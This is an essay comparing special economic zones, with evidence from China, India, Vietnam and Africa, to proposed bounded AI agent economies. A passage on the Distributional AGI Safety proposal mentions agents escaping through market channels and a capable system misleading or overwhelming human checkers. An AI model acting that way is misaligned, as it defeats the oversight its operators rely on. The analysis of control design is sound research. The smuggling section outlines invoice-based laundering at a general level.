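# Special economic zones as evidence on governing bounded AI agent economies

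## What are a special economic zone and a bounded agent economy, and why compare them?

A special economic zone is an area inside a country where some business, tax, customs or labour rules differ from those in the rest of the country. Governments create zones mainly to attract foreign investment and raise exports, and sometimes to test a reform in one place before extending it. The first modern zone opened in 1959, and more than 140 economies now have at least one.

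A bounded agent economy is a set of markets where AI agents trade with each other under their own rules, with controlled links to the human economy. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making transactions with little human direction. The idea of a bounded agent economy is much newer than that of a special economic zone and is still mostly theoretical. Researchers at Google DeepMind set it out in September 2025. Delaware, where more than a million businesses have their legal home, is proposing a related scheme, a supervised sandbox in which an AI agent could run a company, sign contracts and own property, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

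In both a special economic zone and a bounded agent economy, an authority relaxes or rewrites the rules inside a border and relies on that border to control where the consequences fall. The reason to compare them is that zones have more than sixty years of results and agent economies have almost none.

### Kinds of zone

*Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, is the standard inventory. It counts an area as a zone if the area has a clear boundary, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. The second criterion excludes the most areas. An ordinary industrial park, for example, has a boundary and a power supply, but it does not count because it is under the same law as the area around it.

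The oldest type is the free trade zone, where traders can land, store, process and re-export goods without paying import duty. It is usually a fenced area next to a port or airport, and its tenants are mostly warehouses and shipping firms. Developed economies still mostly use this model, with logistics hubs making up 91 per cent of their zones, compared with 8 per cent worldwide.

An export processing zone is a fenced area for factories. Firms there import materials and machinery duty-free and often get a tax holiday, typically on condition that they export most of their output. Across the developing world, this type has broadened into the multi-activity zone, which offers customs, tax and regulatory relief to almost any kind of business. Multi-activity zones make up 62 per cent of all zones.

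Wide-area zones cover a whole city or province, including the people who live there. Shenzhen, across the border from Hong Kong, is the best-known example. The average zone covers about one square kilometre, while the largest wide-area zones cover thousands. According to UNCTAD, the largest ones began as a way to pilot economic reforms. That makes them the zones most similar to a bounded agent economy, which would also be a working economy under different rules and not just a place to store goods.

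A zone does not have to be a defined area of land. Some countries give zone benefits to single factories wherever they stand, as Mexico did with its maquiladoras, the assembly plants that import parts duty-free and export the finished product. UNCTAD found 8,368 of these "free points" and left them out of its count of zones. Mauritius has never tied its export processing regime to any particular place. In these cases the border is a legal status attached to a firm, and officials police it through licences and accounts. Software agents have no location in the ordinary sense, but an agent economy can still be compared to a zone because a zone does not need a physical border.

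### From Shannon to 5,383 zones

Free ports are centuries old, but the modern zone began at Shannon Airport in Ireland in 1959. By 1975 there were 79 zones in 29 countries. China took up the idea in 1979, as it began to open its economy to foreign capital. Within a few decades, Shenzhen grew from a small settlement into a globally important manufacturing centre. Hainan, an island province in the south, became the country's largest zone in 1988.

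China's experience matters for any scheme that starts as a contained experiment, because special status spread until it was close to being the rule. Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World* (2018), an essay by an advocate of zones, reports that Shanghai gained its Pudong district in 1990 and that the capitals of all the interior provinces and autonomous regions received special status in 1992. The essay also argues that no country apart from China, with Dubai as a partial exception, has produced sustained growth through zones. UNCTAD is less severe, crediting zones with a key part in the industrialisation of several export-oriented economies, but it concedes that many other zones are half empty or have few links to local suppliers.

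Mixed results did not slow the spread of zones. Countries copied their successful neighbours and competed with them for the same investors, so zones spread in waves, region by region. The 2019 inventory lists 5,383 zones in 147 economies, including 2,543 in China and 373 in India, with another 507 planned. It counts every zone established by law, whether or not it is busy. No newer UNCTAD count seems to exist, as UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still relies on the 2019 estimate. *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development*, an announcement by the international association of science parks (IASP), gives a higher figure of over 7,000, but this covers the zones represented by a group of member associations and is not comparable.

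### One shipment, two lines

A special economic zone has one border with foreign countries and another with the rest of its own country. A government that opens a customs-free zone loosens control at the foreign border but keeps it at the domestic one.

Hainan is now the largest example. On 18 December 2025, China began treating the whole island, more than 30,000 square kilometres, as a separate customs area. Xinhua's *China turns Hainan Island into special customs supervision zone in opening-up drive* (2025) gives the official formula as "freer access at the first line" and "regulated access at the second line". The share of products that can enter the island tariff-free rose from 21 to 74 per cent.

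Suppose a ship lands a tonne of polypropylene, a common plastic, at Yangpu, one of the island's eight first-line ports. A chemical company in Hainan quoted by China Daily (2025) puts the price at around 6,000 yuan a tonne and the import tariff at 6.5 per cent, so the duty is about 390 yuan. The importer pays none of it at the first line. If the importer then sells the plastic on to Vietnam, China never collects the duty. Such duty-free re-export is the classic business of a free trade zone.

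If the importer instead sends the plastic to the mainland unchanged, it crosses the second line through one of ten designated ports. Customs there taxes it as though it had just arrived from abroad, as China Briefing's *How Companies Can Leverage the 30% Added Value Rule in Hainan* explains. The importer then owes the 390 yuan that the zone had postponed.

The interesting case is a factory in Hainan that moulds the plastic into, say, food containers and sells those to the mainland. The containers cross free of tariff if the work done on the island added enough value. CTILS's *Hainan FTP*, a guide for companies, gives the test. Write V for the value added by processing, M for the imported materials and D for materials bought within China. The exemption applies when

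V / (M + D) ≥ 0.30

If the factory uses 6,000 yuan of imported plastic and no other materials, it must add 1,800 yuan of value to avoid the tariff. If it also buys 1,000 yuan of Chinese pigment and lids, the threshold rises to 2,100 yuan. With the plastic alone, a factory whose books show 1,790 yuan of added value owes the ordinary tariff, while another 10 yuan would exempt it, so the tariff at the second line depends partly on accounting. Import VAT and consumption tax are payable either way.

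The first goods sold under the exemption were 3,300 boxes of chocolate, flown from Haikou to Beijing and the inland city of Hanzhong on the opening day, according to a separate China Daily report (2025). Sales have stayed small since. Xinhua's *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026) reports local authorities' figures showing that, by 31 May 2026, mainland sales under the 30 per cent rule had reached 580 million yuan and saved companies about 30 million yuan in tariffs. Hainan's imports and exports over the same five and a half months came to 174 billion yuan, so the exempt sales were equal to about a third of one per cent of that trade.

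The authorities have meanwhile been making the crossing easier. They cut the number of items on a customs manifest from 105 to 33 for some imports, and shortened the declaration for goods leaving the island by more than 60 per cent. Traders understandably welcome this, but inspectors can't check information that the forms no longer collect, and the officials who decide how much to ask for also want the port to grow.

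### The proposal for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) predict in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI agents will form a new layer of the economy, where they trade with each other faster than people can follow. They expect this because companies are deploying agents quickly and common protocols now let agents from different makers communicate. They call the new layer a "sandbox economy". The name is a little misleading, since a sandbox suggests something built on purpose, and they fear that nobody will design this economy deliberately.

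One of their examples works like the plastic in Hainan. Two people want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and each has an AI assistant. One person cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants negotiate with each other and with a third agent that handles the booking. One gives way and receives payment in a currency that only agents use, which it can spend later on something its own user wants more. Only machines take part in the bargaining, but the transaction crosses the boundary at both ends because it starts with what a person wants and ends with a real room.

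Two properties describe such an economy, its origin and its permeability. People can construct it intentionally, or it can emerge spontaneously as adoption spreads. Permeability is how far events inside can affect the outside, and vice versa. The two properties vary independently. An intentional, sealed economy would be a laboratory. If an economy were spontaneous and fully permeable, agents would in practice be joining the existing human economy, which is where Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead. Some separation might also arise by accident if people and agents find it awkward to do business with each other.

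Their main argument for insulation is that agents can act faster than people can respond. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs appear to have driven a sudden collapse in US share prices, and those programs were far simpler than today's agents. If agents negotiating over hotel rooms or computing time fell into a similar spiral, a barrier would give people time to act before the damage reached wages, savings or supplies. A sealed environment would also keep fraud and exploitation among agents from causing real losses.

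However, they do not recommend sealing the sandbox completely, which they say would make it useless. Agents are worth having because they buy, book and build things for people.

They want partial insulation. For instance, agents might use a separate currency with supervised exchange, or agents in high-risk sectors might first go through sealed trials while those elsewhere face lighter treatment. But under any design, how well a barrier contains a crisis depends on how much of all economic activity runs through the sandbox, and if most commerce moved inside, little would be left outside to protect.

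A second paper by largely the same team, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes stricter limits. The researchers worry less about market crashes than about the possibility that agents with complementary skills, each limited alone, could together reach general human-level ability without anyone noticing when it happened. They therefore propose separating the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check their outputs before those took effect in the world. The researchers acknowledge a "leakage problem" with this design, which is that the market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so is a possible escape route. Human checks may also fail, since a capable system could mislead the checkers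 or overwhelm them with requests.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the permeability of an agent economy as a collective property that results from human choices but that no single actor controls. A bank that lets agents open accounts raises it slightly, as does a shop that accepts their orders, but neither decides the total. Lowering it requires many parties to hold back together, when each would gain by connecting. The same passage also calls permeability "controllable", which can be true only if somebody solves that coordination problem. A state that creates a zone has a head start because it already runs the customs service and can set the border between the zone and the rest of the country by decree. If borders leak even then, there is little reason to expect better from an agent economy that has no such central authority.

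### What corresponds to what

The comparison rests on four pairs.

| In a zone | In a bounded agent economy | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Second line | Interface with human markets | Controls what passes into the wider economy |
| Customs officer | Oversight agent, an AI system that monitors other agents | Inspects crossings and stops suspect ones |
| Tariff gap | Rule gap | Makes a crossing profitable |
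| Zone authority | Platform operator | Runs the place, admits participants and usually gains from growth |

In a bounded agent economy, the closest counterpart to the first line is the set of rules on which agents and outside data may enter, though the match is inexact.

The third row needs the most explaining. A tariff gap is the difference between the duty on the mainland and the duty in the zone, 390 yuan on the tonne of plastic. A rule gap is the same thing for any kind of rule: what someone saves by doing inside the boundary what a stricter rule would govern outside it. Let g be that saving, c the cost of routing the business through the zone, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Breaking the rules at the border pays, for someone who looks only at money, when

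g > c + pF

The same calculation applies to lawful use, except that the last term is zero. A factory that really moulds containers in Hainan and one that only pretends to are both responding to the gap, g. A government can narrow the gap, raise the cost of crossing or inspect more, but narrowing the gap makes the zone less attractive, and the other two measures slow down honest trade.

Searches found no published comparison between the record of zones and the proposals for agent economies. The closest work is AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, in which the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028. An AI plans production in these zones, the usual red tape does not apply, and the zones grow faster because they can trade with the human economy. AI 2027 does not examine how real zones have fared. Tomašev and colleagues look elsewhere for precedents,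 chiefly to high-frequency trading and to community currencies, the local money that some towns and associations issue.

This is an argument by analogy and should be given only that much weight. Zones can show which mechanisms have caused borders of this sort to fail, and under what conditions, so we can ask whether the same conditions hold for agents. They can't be used to estimate the probability that an agent economy will go wrong. High-frequency trading is probably a better guide to what happens inside a fast market, but it is much less useful for understanding a government that creates an exception, acquires tenants who profit from it, and later wants to change the terms. The pilots that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, an agent economy for a university campus's energy grid or for one farming district's water supply, also look rather like small zones.

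### Steerable or haven

Governments also justify zones as a form of containment. UNCTAD notes that a zone can be used to confine a "race to the bottom" in taxes and standards to a limited area. For both zones and agent economies, the question is whether containment works, and answering it requires two separate tests.

A bounded economy is steerable if its overseer can see what happens in it, change its rules, and close it without unacceptable losses. Tomašev and colleagues make steerable markets their goal but do not define the term. This definition is deliberately strict, since legal authority alone does not satisfy it. In many zones, national health and safety law formally applies, yet UNCTAD reports weak controls and limited enforcement because officials do not want to disturb the businesses there. To judge whether a zone is steerable, one would ask whether customs officials know what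 the warehouses contain, whether a government has ever tightened the terms against the tenants' wishes, and what it lost when it tried to close a zone. For an agent economy, one would ask whether overseers can trace a harmful outcome to the agents behind it, and whether people could still get groceries and wages if someone switched the market off.

A bounded economy is a haven if its existence lowers compliance with the rules that apply outside it. A zone full of counterfeit goods that never leave would fail other tests, but it would not be a haven in this sense. The evidence has to come from outside the zone, such as more smuggled goods in nearby markets, or firms that used to pay a tax and now route their sales through the zone. It also has to rule out that the same people would have broken the same rules anyway by another route. For agents, the equivalent would be a company that sends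 a task into the sandbox because a law on credit decisions or personal data would have stopped its own staff from doing it.

A zone can be both steerable and a haven. A government may know what the zone is for and have the power to close it, but leave it open because the fees are good. Better monitoring would not change that. Conversely, an economy that has escaped its overseer's control might not damage compliance elsewhere, at least for a time. Permeability affects both tests, because a sealed economy could not be a haven and would be easy to close. Each link to the human economy makes an agent economy more valuable and increases the number of people who would lose something if it closed.

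## Do zones create new activity, or draw it from elsewhere?

Governments accept the risks of a special economic zone because they expect growth, but a busy zone is weak evidence that the zone caused any. Its factories may have moved there from a nearby town, in which case the country has gained little and given up some tax revenue. The government may also have chosen a place that would have prospered anyway. Studies that try to account for both problems find that zones in China created a good deal of new activity. Results elsewhere are mixed, and any benefit to the surrounding area usually fades within 10 to 50 kilometres.

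### Separating the zone from the place

China gained 663 provincial zones in 2006. In 2004, a typical county that was about to get one already had more than twice the economic output of a typical county that was not, and nearly four times as many manufacturing firms (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019, *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*). Simply comparing the two groups of counties in 2008 would therefore have credited the zones with a lead that was already there in 2004.

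Economists usually handle this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (zone after − zone before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If a village with a zone goes from 1,000 jobs to 1,500, while a similar village without one goes from 600 to 700, the estimated effect is 500 − 100 = 400 jobs. The difference in the villages' starting sizes doesn't affect the estimate. The method assumes that both villages would have changed by the same amount if there had been no zone. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether job numbers in the two villages changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

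A boundary comparison is stricter because it covers only a narrow strip on either side of the zone's border, where land, roads and workers are much the same and the main difference is the rules.

Neither method accounts for displacement, in which a zone draws activity from elsewhere instead of creating it, and displacement inflates the estimate. Suppose a zone gains 100 jobs, 40 of them from the comparison village. Only 60 jobs are new, but difference-in-differences adds the village's loss to the zone's gain and gives an effect of 140. Boundary comparisons are especially prone to this error, because a firm that moves for a tax break has little reason to move further than it must. The only remedy is to check separately whether the neighbouring areas shrank.

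### The zones China founded in 2006

Lu and colleagues had unusually good data for this. They combined censuses from 2004 and 2008, covering 3.1 million manufacturing firms, with lists of the villages inside each zone. They studied zones founded between 2005 and 2008, nearly all in 2006, so the 2008 census shows conditions after about two years. Favoured firms in these zones paid corporate tax of 15 to 24 per cent instead of 33, and got cheap land and easier access to bank loans.

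After two years, the zone villages had 58 per cent more capital, 35 per cent more employment and 49 per cent more output than they would have had without the zone. Productivity rose by 1.5 per cent within a year and wages by 2.9 per cent within two. The table gives the main estimates and three checks, all in per cent.

| | Zone villages | Zone side of the boundary, within 1,000 metres | Whole counties with a zone | Villages without a zone, in counties with one |
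|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 58 | 63 | 13 | 3 (not significant) |
| Employment | 35 | 50 | 16 | 7 |
| Output | 49 | 60 | 17 | 12 |
| Number of firms | 29 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

The county figures are much smaller, mostly because many villages in a county have no zone. But if the zones had only moved firms between villages in the same county, the county would have gained nothing.

The last column tests directly for local displacement by comparing the zones' neighbours with villages in counties that had no zone. There were about 14 neighbouring villages for each zone village, so even if every new job in the zones had come from them, each would have lost only around 4 per cent of its employment. (This assumes that zone villages started with about 1.6 times as many jobs as the others, which was the ratio for firms.) The neighbours instead gained 7 per cent, give or take 7 points, which is enough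 to rule out wholesale displacement within counties. Lu and colleagues also removed nearby villages from the comparison group, first those within 2 kilometres and then step by step out to 20, and their estimates barely changed.

The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size is less certain. Without an adjustment for the villages' starting characteristics, the estimated effect on capital falls from 58 per cent to 33 per cent. The headline figure thus depends heavily on the adjustment, although Lu and colleagues regard the two estimates as consistent.

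Between 80 and 90 per cent of the growth came from firms entering and leaving. Existing firms contributed only about one percentage point of the 35 per cent rise in employment. Studying the area within 20 kilometres of a zone cannot rule out that new firms were diverted from farther away. If an investor planned a factory in another province but built it in the zone instead, it appears in the census as a new firm. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new firms they counted may be relocations of this kind.

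Their cost-benefit calculation starts from the county estimates that the zones raised profits by about 16 per cent and wage bills by about 19 per cent. Firms in these counties made 168.67 billion yuan in 2006. Without the zones they would have made 168.67 / 1.1595 = 145.47 billion, so the calculation attributes the other 23.20 billion to the zones. Repeating this step for wages and for the following two years gives a total benefit of 22.60 billion US dollars. The cost is 6.98 billion dollars, which is the corporate tax the state would have collected at the normal rate on the profits firms would have made without the zones, minus the tax it actually collected. The net gain is 15.62 billion dollars.

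This calculation probably overstates the zones' net benefit. The costs leave out roads, power lines and discounted land, although city governments mostly built zones on farmland they had expropriated for less than its market price. The benefits include all extra wages, even those the same workers would have earned in another county. But the calculation also leaves out any gains after 2008.

### How far away the losses fall

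Foreign investors choose between cities, not villages, so a study of foreign investment has to look for losses further away. Jin Wang, who co-wrote the village study, had already done this in a 2013 paper on Chinese municipalities. According to Wang's summary in *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (2019), a municipality's own zones raised its foreign investment per head by 112 per cent, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew 33 per cent of it away.

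Wang concludes that the zones created more activity than they diverted, which is a fair reading of the averages. But a city without a zone lost a third of its foreign investment because of its neighbours' zones. This gave such cities a strong reason to ask for zones of their own, which may help explain why special status spread across so much of China. Wang reports that the later zones raised wages less and caused more distortion. By then firms could choose among many similar places, so a new zone was more likely to attract activity that would otherwise have gone to an older one.

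Displacement also depends on how easily firms and workers can move. Wang argues that China's zones did well partly because labour and capital were less mobile there than in rich countries, so outsiders could not easily move in and compete away the benefits. In the United States and Europe, where both move freely, she expects more relocation and less net gain. A 2012 French study fits this pattern. It found that French zones increased activity in the areas they targeted but caused a lot of displacement, according to *The birth of edge cities in China*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation.

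Two other studies of Chinese cities, both discussed by Lu and colleagues, found mixed results for provincial zones and favourable ones for national zones. Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2016) used data from 1988 to 2010 and found that national zones substantially raised a city's GDP per head. Nearby cities gained as well, and their gains grew over the first ten years. Provincial zones, the kind founded in 2006, had no significant effect on GDP. They may have been too small to measurably change a whole city's GDP, or part of their output may have come at the expense of other districts.

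Zheng and colleagues (2017) examined 110 industrial parks in eight large Chinese cities. After a park opened, plants in it became 25.7 per cent more productive and their wages rose by 12.7 per cent. Within two kilometres of the park, productivity rose by 12 per cent and wages by 6 per cent. These effects are far larger than those in the village study, perhaps because the parks were in big cities, with skilled workers and suppliers close by.

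### Weaker results outside China

Zones elsewhere have generally not matched China's record. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, assembled data on 346 zones in 22 countries. Few zones publish reliable figures, so they used each zone's brightness at night in satellite images as a measure of its activity. Between 2007 and 2012 the average zone became 14.7 per cent brighter, but the median zone only 2.8 per cent. The ratio of zone growth to national growth averaged 0.98, so the zones roughly kept pace with their countries. Only 65 grew considerably faster, and one in four fell well behind.

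This comparison with a national average is not an estimate of the zones' effect. A zone that kept pace in a declining region may have done a lot of good. Night-light data also don't capture a factory's switch to more valuable products if it uses no more light. Even so, most of the zones did not outgrow the rest of the country, although governments gave them tax breaks and infrastructure for that purpose.

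India is the most disputed case. A 2005 law offered generous tax exemptions and let private developers as well as the state set up zones, some of which consist of a single firm. *Do special economic zones induce developmental spillovers?* (Alkon, 2018) compared census data from 2001 and 2011 and found that the zones had not brought local social and economic development. Alkon blames state politicians, who used publicly owned development corporations to enrich themselves.

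Evidence from individual firms is not much more favourable to zones. Görg and Mulyukova's *Place-Based Policies and Agglomeration Economies* (2022) compares firms inside Indian zones with firms more than 40 kilometres away. Productivity growth inside the zones fell by about 15 per cent on average, and firms within 15 kilometres showed no consistent effect. The published version, *Place-based policies and firm performance* (2024), finds no discernible benefit for productivity growth overall, with declines in publicly owned zones and increases in private ones.

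*Place-based Policies, Structural Change and Female Labor* (Gallé, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) used a census of all Indian firms, including the small informal ones that most studies miss, to compare towns and villages at different distances from 147 zones. Between 2005 and 2013, non-farm employment grew 52 percentage points more in places that hosted a zone than in places 20 to 25 kilometres away. It grew 22 points more within 5 kilometres of the zone and 16 points more between 5 and 10 kilometres. The average place had 290 non-farm workers, so 52 points amounts to about 150 jobs. Farm employment fell at the same time, mainly among women, while women's employment in manufacturing rose.

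These findings conflict less than they appear to. A zone can move people from fields into factories without making the factories more efficient, and new jobs do not automatically improve local infrastructure, which is mainly what Alkon measured. Gallé and colleagues think the jobs were new, and they found no losses within 50 kilometres. Their data stop at that distance, so they could not have seen a firm that dropped plans for a factory in another state. Hyun and Ravi (2018), in *Place-based Development*, found that activity rose across areas several times the size of India's zones, but that workers with higher incomes and more skills benefited differently from the rest.

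Recent work on Africa is more encouraging than the reputation of the continent's zones would suggest. Alexianu, Saab and colleagues (2019), in *Doing Special Economic Zones right*, singled out sub-Saharan Africa for its underperforming zones. Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova (2025), in *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa*, studied households rather than firms in ten African countries. They compared families living at the same distance from a zone site, some before the zone opened and some after. Every site in the comparison eventually got a zone, so they avoided comparing promising places with unpromising ones.

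Families within 10 kilometres of a zone became wealthier, by roughly the difference associated with owning a personal computer in Nigeria in 2008. More had electricity, sanitation and refrigerators. The gain was similar for long-term residents, so it can't be explained by richer people moving in. Beyond 10 kilometres there was no significant effect, good or bad. This gives some reassurance that zones don't draw wealth from nearby areas, but it also means that a government can't expect one zone to make a whole region wealthier.

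*Special Economic Zones and Firm Performance* (Nguyen, Mau and Treibich, 2024) compares working zones in Vietnam with zones that the authorities planned and then cancelled for political or financial reasons. Officials had judged both sets of places suitable, which removes much of the bias in the choice of site, though not all if the cancelled zones were the weaker projects. Firms that entered a working zone increased employment by 18.3 per cent, sales by 55.3 per cent and output per worker by 25.9 per cent. Other firms in the same commune, the lowest level of local government, also increased their sales and productivity, but by less.

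Tafese, Lay and Tran (2025) reached a compatible result for Vietnamese workers in *From Fields to Factories*, which traced the built-up area of zones in satellite images from 2009 to 2019. As the zones expanded, people moved out of self-employment, and wages and formal contracts became more common. Workers in domestic firms and household businesses also earned more, and women accounted for most of the improvement.

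### What makes a zone an enclave

A zone is an enclave when its firms import their materials, export their products and have few dealings with the area around them. Such a zone may export a great deal and still do little for its neighbours. Benefits spread beyond a zone only if its firms buy from local suppliers, sell to local customers or employ people who later take their skills elsewhere, and if local firms can use what they learn from the zone.

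The zone's border can discourage such contact. Under India's rules, a local company that supplied a zone counted as an exporter and paid no tax or tariff on the sale. Gallé and colleagues explain that goods the zone sold to the domestic market bore import duty. Local firms could therefore easily supply the zone but had less reason to buy from it. The duty protected domestic producers from tax-free competition, but it also kept cheaper inputs from firms that could have used them.

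The association between a zone's growth and growth nearby also weakens with distance. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019), in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth*, measured the lights around the same 346 zones. When a zone's lights grew by an extra 10 percentage points, lights grew by an extra 3.8 points within 10 kilometres, 3.4 within 20 and 2.2 within 50. The zone may not have caused all of this growth, since a new motorway or power station could brighten both the zone and its surroundings. After they allowed for differences between regions, the figures fell to 2.7, 1.1 and 0.2, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero.

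Areas around remote zones also grew more slowly. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose attribute this to a lack of nearby firms and workers for the zone to deal with, and they advise against building zones in isolated regions. Location seems to matter less for growth inside the zone. Lu and colleagues found that Chinese zones with poor transport and market access grew about as much as those with good access. A remote zone can therefore report good results while having few links to the economy around it.

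Local firms gain little from a nearby zone if the gap in technology is too wide. Nguyen and colleagues report that domestic firms in Vietnam became more productive when the foreign investors in the zone came from other developing countries, but not when they came from rich ones. Research described by IGC found larger spillovers from Chinese parks that had more skilled workers, fewer state-owned firms and a better fit with the city's existing industries. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found no sign that a high-tech focus made a difference to the surrounding area, and they conclude that governments should match a zone to local skills instead of trying to attract high-tech companies.

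In India, a zone's size and ownership also mattered. Görg and Mulyukova found strong productivity gains in zones of above-average area, despite losses overall. They suspect that single-firm zones invite political favours, while large zones with many tenants can become industrial clusters.

### What this implies for an agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. The record of zones suggests that partial insulation also reduces benefits. Benefits spread from the zones through purchases, sales, hiring and learning, and they were weaker where there was less contact. A boundary that slows all dealings between agents and people to stop a crash among the agents from spreading would also delay the cheaper bookings and better-managed supplies that justify having agents. No study of zones has compared the harm avoided by tightening a border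 with the benefit lost, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

The trade-off can be more severe for some channels than for others. India taxed what left its zones but not what entered them. The designers of an agent economy could similarly let agents buy data freely while holding back large payments to the outside, or release a research result after review but not let agents act on it automatically. The case for such a design depends on harm and benefit passing through different channels. If the same channel carries both, as when one payment system handles ordinary purchases and fraud, the designer has to choose how much of both to accept.

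A zone's effects fade over a few kilometres because people commute and goods cost money to move. But an agent can deal with a customer in another country as easily as with one next door, so both benefits and losses could spread much more widely. If Wang is right that mobility leads zones to divert activity rather than create it, displacement should be a bigger problem for agents than for factories. It would also be harder to detect, since the losses could be spread thinly across a whole economy instead of falling on nearby villages.

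In the example of the two travellers whose assistants bargained over the same holiday accommodation, the operator of the agent market would record a booking. If the successful traveller would otherwise have booked the same room on an ordinary website, that booking is displacement, and the only gain is the time saved and perhaps a better match between guests and rooms. An operator who reported the total value of bookings as growth would make the same mistake as a minister who counts every factory in a zone as growth. Displacement would also matter for oversight, because business that moves into the agent market for its looser rules, even if lawful, reduces the share of the economy that the ordinary rules cover.

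Studies of zones suggest better ways to measure the effects of an agent market. A government could open the market to some towns earlier than others and compare them, much as Abagna and colleagues compared African households before and after a zone opened. It could also use as a comparison group firms that it had approved for entry but then kept out for unrelated reasons, similar to the cancelled zones in Vietnam. Both methods could mistakenly add losses outside the market to its benefits instead of subtracting them. If a shop in the market takes customers from a shop outside, the market looks better in the comparison the more the outside shop loses. The evaluation would therefore need to cover all the shops that compete for the same customers, including those that never joined.

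## How do smuggled goods and illicit money pass through zones?

Zones attract smugglers and money launderers for some of the same reasons they attract honest traders: good ports, low costs and few delays. Most smuggling and laundering methods depend on false paperwork, and they work best where officials know little about who owns the goods. Countries with more zones export more counterfeits, although nobody has shown that the zones are the cause. The clearest case of a zone's special status undermining the rules outside it is Hainan in 1984, when the island's own officials took part in the illicit trade.

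### How goods and money get through

The simplest method is diversion across the second line. A trader brings cigarettes into the zone duty-free and declares them for export. The paperwork shows that they went abroad, but a truck takes them into the domestic market. To make the quantities match, the trader may ship a container of something worthless in their place, or bribe a guard to stamp the forms. The state loses the duty, and shops that sell taxed cigarettes lose customers.

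Relabelling goods in a zone hides where they came from. For example, unbranded trainers arrive from one country, workers in the zone add a logo and new boxes, and the trainers leave with documents that name a different point of departure. *Why do countries export fakes* (2018), a report by the OECD and the EU's intellectual property office, describes this use of transit points. Customs officers generally have less power over goods in transit than over imports, so they are less likely to stop fakes in transit.

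Criminals can also move money through zones by misstating prices on invoices, which investigators call trade-based money laundering. Suppose a drug trafficker wants to get 900,000 dollars to an associate abroad. The associate's company in a zone ships goods worth 100,000 dollars and bills the trafficker's company for 1 million dollars. The trafficker's bank records a payment for imports, and 900,000 dollars has crossed the border with no goods to match it. Billing too little moves value in the opposite direction. Customs officers normally check declared prices because the duty depends on them, but goods in a free trade zone are exempt from duty, so officers have less reason to question a false price.

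Smuggling and money laundering are easier when nobody can tell who owns the goods. Shell firms, which exist in law but have little or no staff or business of their own, can hide the owner. One shell firm can buy a consignment in the zone, sell it to another the same afternoon and close a month later. If the zone keeps thin records, or lets firms register without having an office there, investigators may find only a name and a postal address.

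The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, found four weaknesses in free trade zones: inadequate safeguards against laundering, relaxed oversight by national authorities, weak procedures for inspecting goods and registering companies, and poor coordination between zone authorities and customs (*Money Laundering Vulnerabilities of Free Trade Zones*, 2010). It illustrated these with individual cases, which show how laundering works but not how common it is. In *Blind Spots*, a report for the research group Global Financial Integrity, Rowden (2022) still blamed inadequate oversight.

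Customs seizures give some idea of what is smuggled through zones. According to Global Trade Review's *Banks face financial crime headache over free trade zones*, a study of seven years of seizures linked to zones found that drugs made up 22 per cent, counterfeits 20 per cent and tobacco 10 per cent. Officers also found weapons, wildlife and food. These shares partly reflect what officers were looking for, and they miss false invoicing, which leaves no goods to seize.

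### When smuggling pays

The general condition for when breaking the rules at a border pays, g > c + pF, takes a more exact form for smuggling. The saving is the tariff, and the penalty is usually the loss of the goods as well as a fine. Let V be the value of the goods, t the tariff rate and f the fine, with c and p as before. Smuggling pays when

tV > c + p(V + f)

or, solving for p, when

p < (tV − c) / (V + f)

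Take goods worth 100 dollars that face a 25 per cent tariff. Smuggling them costs 5 dollars and the fine is 50. The smuggler saves 25 − 5 = 20 dollars and risks 100 + 50 = 150, so smuggling pays while the chance of being caught is below 20 / 150, or 13.3 per cent. (This values the lost goods at their price before duty. If the smuggler could have sold them for 125 dollars, the threshold would be 11.4 per cent.)

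A government can lower the threshold to 10 per cent by doubling either the fine or the cost of smuggling. Halving the tariff lowers it to 5 per cent, but also reduces what the government collects from honest importers. Shell firms raise the threshold to 20 per cent if the smuggler stands to lose only the goods, because a firm with no assets can't pay a fine.

Corruption can make smuggling profitable even where inspections are frequent. The smuggler in the example loses 10 dollars on average when the chance of being caught is 20 per cent. If a 10-dollar bribe reduces that chance to 2 per cent, the smuggler makes 7 dollars on average after paying it.

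Counterfeits cannot be imported legally even if the tariff is paid, so cutting tariffs would not discourage people from smuggling them. If a fake costs 20 dollars to make and sells for 100, with the same smuggling cost and fine, the trade is profitable until the chance of being caught reaches 50 per cent.

The same example shows that light inspection, which attracts firms to the zone, also leaves it open to smuggling. Suppose officers open one container in ten at random and recognise half of the frauds inside. The chance of being caught is then 5 per cent, and the smuggler makes 12.50 dollars on every 100 dollars' worth of goods. To make smuggling unprofitable, the officers would have to open about 27 per cent of containers. If ten containers in every thousand held smuggled goods, they would open 267 to catch one or two smugglers, and nearly all the delay would fall on honest firms, which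 may have chosen the zone because it promised not to delay them.

Officers can reduce this burden by choosing which containers to open, but for that they need reliable information about the goods and their owners.

### Do more zones mean more counterfeits?

The main statistical evidence comes from a study that the OECD and the EU's intellectual property office published in March 2018. Wajsman (2018), in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones*, a presentation by the office's chief economist, sets out the method. The study compares countries over the years 2011 to 2013, using a model that in simplified form is

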